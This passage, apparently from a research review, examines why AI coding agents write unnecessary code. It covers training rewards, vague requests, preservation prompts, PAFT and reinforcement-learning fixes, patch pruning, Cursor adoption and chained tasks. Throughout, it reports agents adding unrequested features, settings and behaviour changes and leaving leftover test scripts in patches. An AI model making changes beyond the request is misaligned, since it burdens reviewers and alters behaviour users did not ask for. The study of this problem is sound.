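The correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because a longer program has more places for a smell to appear. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) shows a related effect of size in Java code written by people. Three measures of size and complexity each had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of defects, but the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.15 after adjusting for the amount of code.

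The evidence about model strength is also narrow. Five models, the best known of them Gemini 2.5 Pro, are too few to establish a general trend, and all are old by late-2026 standards. None of the tasks involved changing an existing repository. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) offers some newer support, since models that solved more standalone problems generally wrote longer and more complex solutions. But longer code may be more complete, and neither study removed code to check whether the programs still worked.

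Results on existing code depend on the kind of task. On the small repairs, models that fixed more bugs generally made smaller edits, which is the opposite of the claim. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found no clear relationship, and Wang and colleagues found little connection between patch length and success, though newer models tended to write longer patches. Only the long DeepSWE tasks clearly support the claim, and the difference between models there is a few points.

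One plausible explanation is that a new feature leaves more decisions open than a one-line bug fix, so a capable model has more chances to add behaviour that the tests don't require. Bloat is little reason to avoid a stronger model if a team mostly fixes small bugs, but a team that assigns whole features to agents has good reason to compare how much unneeded code each model leaves as well as how many tasks it solves.

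## Why agents write unnecessary code, what it costs and what reduces it

The remedy for unnecessary code depends on why the agent wrote it. Suppose an agent fixes the Django username bug and also adds a setting nobody asked for. Its training may have rewarded working code without penalizing length. The request may have been vague, or the agent may not have known what the rest of the codebase already handles. The extra lines could also be left over from debugging.

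### Where the extra code comes from

Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code in recent agents' patches to the fix itself and only about 4% to debugging. Some older agents left more debugging and test files behind. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' patches with those of 28 systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The four systems with the most bloated patches left test edits or reproduction scripts in 79% to 100% of their successful patches, a larger share than any other system. A harness could delete such scripts automatically, but that would hardly change a recent agent's patch.

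The evidence on training is more direct. Models learn to code partly by trial and error, with a reward for each attempt that passes its tests. If the reward ignores size, a 60-line repair gets the same reward as a one-line repair. Zhu and colleagues, who built the 400 small repair tasks, tested the effect of changing the reward on the small model Qwen3-4B. Its working repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.189 after training for correctness alone, and 0.050 when the reward also penalised size. This shows that penalising size matters, but not how much of GPT-5.5's or Gemini's bloat comes from their training.

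Unclear requests may also cause unnecessary code, but the evidence is weaker. In the small repairs, the largest average excess, 0.353, came from bugs in slice bounds, which set where a section of a list starts and ends. These bugs weren't especially hard, since models fixed 87.4% of them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models treat a wrong boundary as a sign that the whole function needs more checks. Their basic request also ended with "Fix and complete my function", and "complete" may have led models to add code. A better test would give agents the same task with a vague request and a precise one, then count the unneeded blocks.

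Agents can also write extra code because they don't know the codebase. It is sensible for an agent to add a check for a missing value if it doesn't know that every caller has already made that check. Luo and colleagues found that the smallest patches came from systems that showed the model code organised by structure, such as functions and classes. These patches changed an average of 73% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 300% more for systems that showed fixed-size windows of text. But a few enormous patches can dominate such averages. If you picked one patch at random from each group, the fixed-window patch would be larger only 12 percentage points more often than it would be smaller.

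Goel and colleagues also found that about 57% of the blocks that the tests didn't need were inside functions that the developer had changed. Editing the wrong part of the code therefore can't explain most of the excess, although an agent can find the right function and still not know what its callers guarantee.

Luo and colleagues favour a broader explanation, that the features that make agents capable also make their patches longer. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers did, and the other systems changed 96% more. But Goel and colleagues found that code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix. Leftover scripts and tests may explain part of the difference between Luo and colleagues' two groups of systems.

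### What instructions achieve

The easiest remedy is to ask for less code. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, limits the model to changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary. It rules out extra features and options, refactoring, and error handling for situations that can't occur. The model should validate data only where it enters the system, for example when a user types it in.

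These rules cover most of the common kinds of unnecessary code, but the agent still needs judgement. In the over-built username fix, it would clearly have to remove the setting that turns the check off, but it could keep the check for a missing username, because a username is user input.

Teams can put similar rules in a project instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `.cursorrules` for Cursor. These files take up context, and Anthropic's *best practices* guide for Claude Code warns that performance degrades as the context window fills. None of the studies here measured whether these files make patches smaller.

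Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the basic request for small repairs. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and every combination improved. The added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed.

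A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, responded differently. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked it to fix real Java bugs. When they added the phrase "with the minimal change" to the request, it fixed 8.3% of the bugs on the first try instead of 5.8%. The average edit grew slightly, from 143 to 149 characters, while the median edit shrank a little. The average includes only the bugs that the model fixed, so it may have grown because the additional fixes needed larger edits.

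At the level of whole repositories, Luo and colleagues found no sign that asking for small patches helps. Systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small changed 209% more lines than developers did, while systems without that instruction changed 191% more. Luo and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt matters far less than how the system produces its repairs.

Their comparison can't establish that, as they partly acknowledge by calling it an association. The systems also differed in their models, tools and ways of working, and a system's designers may have added the instruction because its patches were too long. People on diets may likewise weigh more than people who aren't, even if the diets work.

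The two studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues compared the code inside one function, while Luo and colleagues counted every changed line, including tests and leftover scripts. An instruction could therefore shrink the fix without stopping an agent from adding a long test file. How recently the model read the instruction may also matter. In the small repairs, the model read it just before writing its answer, but an agent may read thousands of lines of code and test output between the instruction and its first edit.

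The instruction works on small repairs, but its effect on whole repositories is still unknown. Goel and colleagues registered a plan to test preservation prompts in a coding agent but didn't carry it out. A team could test this itself by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the added sentence, then comparing the lines of non-test code and the resolve rate.

### Training models to make smaller edits

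Yang and colleagues changed the model's training instead of the request. Their method, PAFT, compares each buggy program with its fixed version and marks the tokens that appear in both. During training, errors on these tokens count twice as much as errors elsewhere, which teaches the model to copy the code that was already right. They trained three small models on 1,535 pairs of programs, then tested them on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Each cell shows the share of bugs fixed on the first try, followed by the average size of the working edits in characters.

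| Model | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7%, 191 | 10.2%, 102 | 13.0%, 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 7.9%, 138 | 6.8%, 110 | 10.1%, 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8%, 143 | 6.1%, 94 | 10.1%, 81 |

All three models fixed more bugs and made smaller edits. In one bug, a loop used `break`, which ends the whole loop, where it needed `continue`, which skips a single item. The original DeepSeek-Coder rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. With ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but added a check for empty text. After PAFT, it changed only that one word.

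More weight on copying isn't always better. When errors on copied tokens counted four times as much, DeepSeek-Coder fixed only 8.2% of the bugs and its average edit grew to 107 characters. The model probably learned more about copying and less about repairing bugs.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method described above. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. A working repair with an excess of 0.33 therefore scored −0.23, which is worse than a failure.

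The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 78.2% of bugs of kinds it hadn't seen in training, compared with 73.5% when the reward covered only correctness. A model trained on examples of minimal fixes instead fixed 93.2% of the familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of the unfamiliar ones, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged, at 33.2%.

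The habit of making small edits also carried over from planted Python bugs to real Java ones. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35, while the share of bugs it fixed fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues produced nearly the same habit by training only a small add-on to the model's weights, and concluded that it is more a preference than a new skill. The effect of their preservation instruction on large models fits that view.

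Neither study trained a leading model or an agent that works across a repository, and their methods depend on knowing a good small fix in advance. For a new feature, the developer's patch could serve as that fix, but developers' patches contain plenty of code that the tests don't need. Goel and colleagues suggest removing unneeded blocks from agents' successful patches before training on them.

### Cleaning up a finished patch

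A harness could also trim the patch after the agent has written it. Goel and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on successful SWE-bench Verified patches, without using the hidden tests to decide what to remove.

Across 3,031 patches, stopping as soon as the agent's own tests passed reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269.

In a self-audit, a model received the issue and its own finished patch, and had to justify or remove each block. For a few models, a closely related model did the audit. In test-based pruning, a program removed one block at a time and kept the removal if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Goel and colleagues then graded the removals with their stricter check, which also compares behaviour with the developer's version.

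| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 | 863 |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded blocks removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still passed | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice the share of unneeded code that the self-audit did, but more than half of what pruning removed was needed. For every 100 patches, pruning removed about 16 unneeded blocks and 19 needed ones, and broke 11 patches that had worked. The self-audit removed about 13 unneeded blocks and 7 needed ones, and broke at most two patches. The two methods covered different sets of patches, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

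Pruning mostly goes wrong when no available test covers what a block of code does. Suppose an agent fixes both username checks, the ASCII one and the Unicode one, but writes a test only for ASCII names. If the project has no test for a Unicode name that ends in a line break, removing the Unicode fix causes no test to fail. The pruning program therefore deletes it, and a hidden test for Unicode names fails. Better tests would help, but they can only protect code for the cases the agent thinks of when writing them.

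Pruning also needs tests that it can run separately and that pass reliably, which ruled out more than 60% of the patches. The self-audit works on almost any patch and was fairly selective. Models dropped 40.5% of the blocks that made unrequested changes to behaviour but only 2.6% of those needed to pass the hidden tests. As a precaution, a harness could run both methods and show the developer the blocks that either one would remove, instead of deleting them automatically.

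Asking a model to rewrite a patch is riskier than asking it to justify each block. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch to shorten. The patches became much smaller, but each of the four systems they tested lost 29 to 44 of its solved tasks, or 8 to 15%.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to shorten patches. Across the four systems, the average excess in changed lines fell from 242% to 4%, although one very verbose system accounts for much of that drop. After shortening, three systems had more solved tasks and one had slightly fewer. The model repaired some failing patches but broke between 5 and 11% of each system's working ones. A developer who already has a working patch cares mainly about that risk.

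### Projects that adopted Cursor

Unneeded code in a single patch may take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens over months in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. The study dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

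The study compared changes in projects that adopted Cursor with changes in similar projects that had not, over the same months. If complexity rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others, Cursor's estimated effect would be roughly the difference. This removes trends that affect both groups, which had been developing similarly before adoption.

In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. After two months, the gain had disappeared. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6%, while the number of commits showed no significant change. The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that looks for likely faults rose by 30.3%, and the total cognitive complexity of the code rose by 41.6%. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which doesn't match its results table.)

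Much of the extra complexity may come from having more code. In a second model that also accounts for each project's size and earlier complexity, Cursor's own effect on complexity falls to about 9%, and its effect on warnings is no longer significant.

He and colleagues also link complexity to slower work later. Their model's coefficient implies that doubling a project's complexity would reduce the lines added the following month by about 39%. The paper gives 64.5%, which seems to come from calculating a rise instead of a fall. By the same coefficient, a 41.6% increase in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, far too little to cancel the first month's gain. He and colleagues agree and suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

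Lines added is also a poor measure of speed in a study of bloat, because an agent that writes 60 lines where one would do appears 60 times as productive. The number of commits stayed flat, which suggests the real gain may have been smaller. A team might also adopt Cursor just as it starts a burst of new work, and matching on past activity can't rule that out.

The study covers early tools. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent mode became the default only in February 2025. The median project was small, with three contributors. Some projects without a Cursor file probably used other AI tools, so the study doesn't strictly compare AI with no AI. It is good evidence that early adopters ended up with more complex code, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with the agents of late 2026.

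### Agents building on their own code

Most benchmarks reset the repository after every task, so an agent never has to work with code it wrote earlier. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) arranged real pull requests from six Python projects into chains of 3 to 11 and had agents work through each chain in order, without resetting the repository. In the main comparison, five models attempted 80 pull requests in 15 chains, using the OpenHands harness.

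| Model | Clean code each time | Building on its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% |

All five models did worse when they had to build on their own work. Shastry and colleagues plot code complexity for three projects. In those projects, the agents' code also tended to become more complex than the developers' code, which sometimes got simpler as the work went on.

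Gemini 3 Pro classified Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures and attributed 20 of them to confusion with an earlier request, rather than to the agent getting lost in its own bloated code. In one case, the agent had to fix a function that reads JSON data, but it saw test results from an earlier task and rebuilt the feature from that task instead. A developer could avoid many such mistakes by starting a new conversation for each task.

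The chained setting also changes several things at once. The agent keeps its old code and conversation, and it must still pass the tests from earlier tasks. Researchers could isolate the effect of the code by clearing the conversation between tasks and comparing agents that continue from agent-written code with agents that continue from the developers' version.

### Will complex code matter less?

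One reply to these findings is that agents also make complex code easier to work with. A developer who inherits a tangled module can ask an agent to explain, shorten or replace it. Karpathy's agents, for instance, shortened their bloated code as soon as he asked. If this keeps getting easier, a team could reasonably accept longer code now and simplify it only when it causes problems.

He et al. accept that this view may be right, because complexity measures were designed for code written by people and may penalise patterns that are hard to read but easy for a machine to check. They still expect readability to matter for as long as people review the code.

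The reply is stronger for unneeded code that does nothing than for code that changes the program's behaviour, as most of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined did. Once other code or a customer depends on that behaviour, an agent can't safely remove the code just because the original request didn't ask for it. Longer code also costs more for an agent to read, though cheaper models could make that cost trivial.

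A direct test would use pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how much unnecessary code they contain. Researchers could build each pair by trimming an agent-written project and checking the result by hand. Agents with no memory of the earlier work would then make the same series of changes to both versions, and developers would review the patches without knowing which version had been trimmed. The researchers would record the resolve rate, the cost, the review time and any later bugs.

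If agents did equally well on both versions at a similar cost, the reply would hold for the agents' share of the work. The untrimmed version's complexity might still slow down human reviewers. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing.
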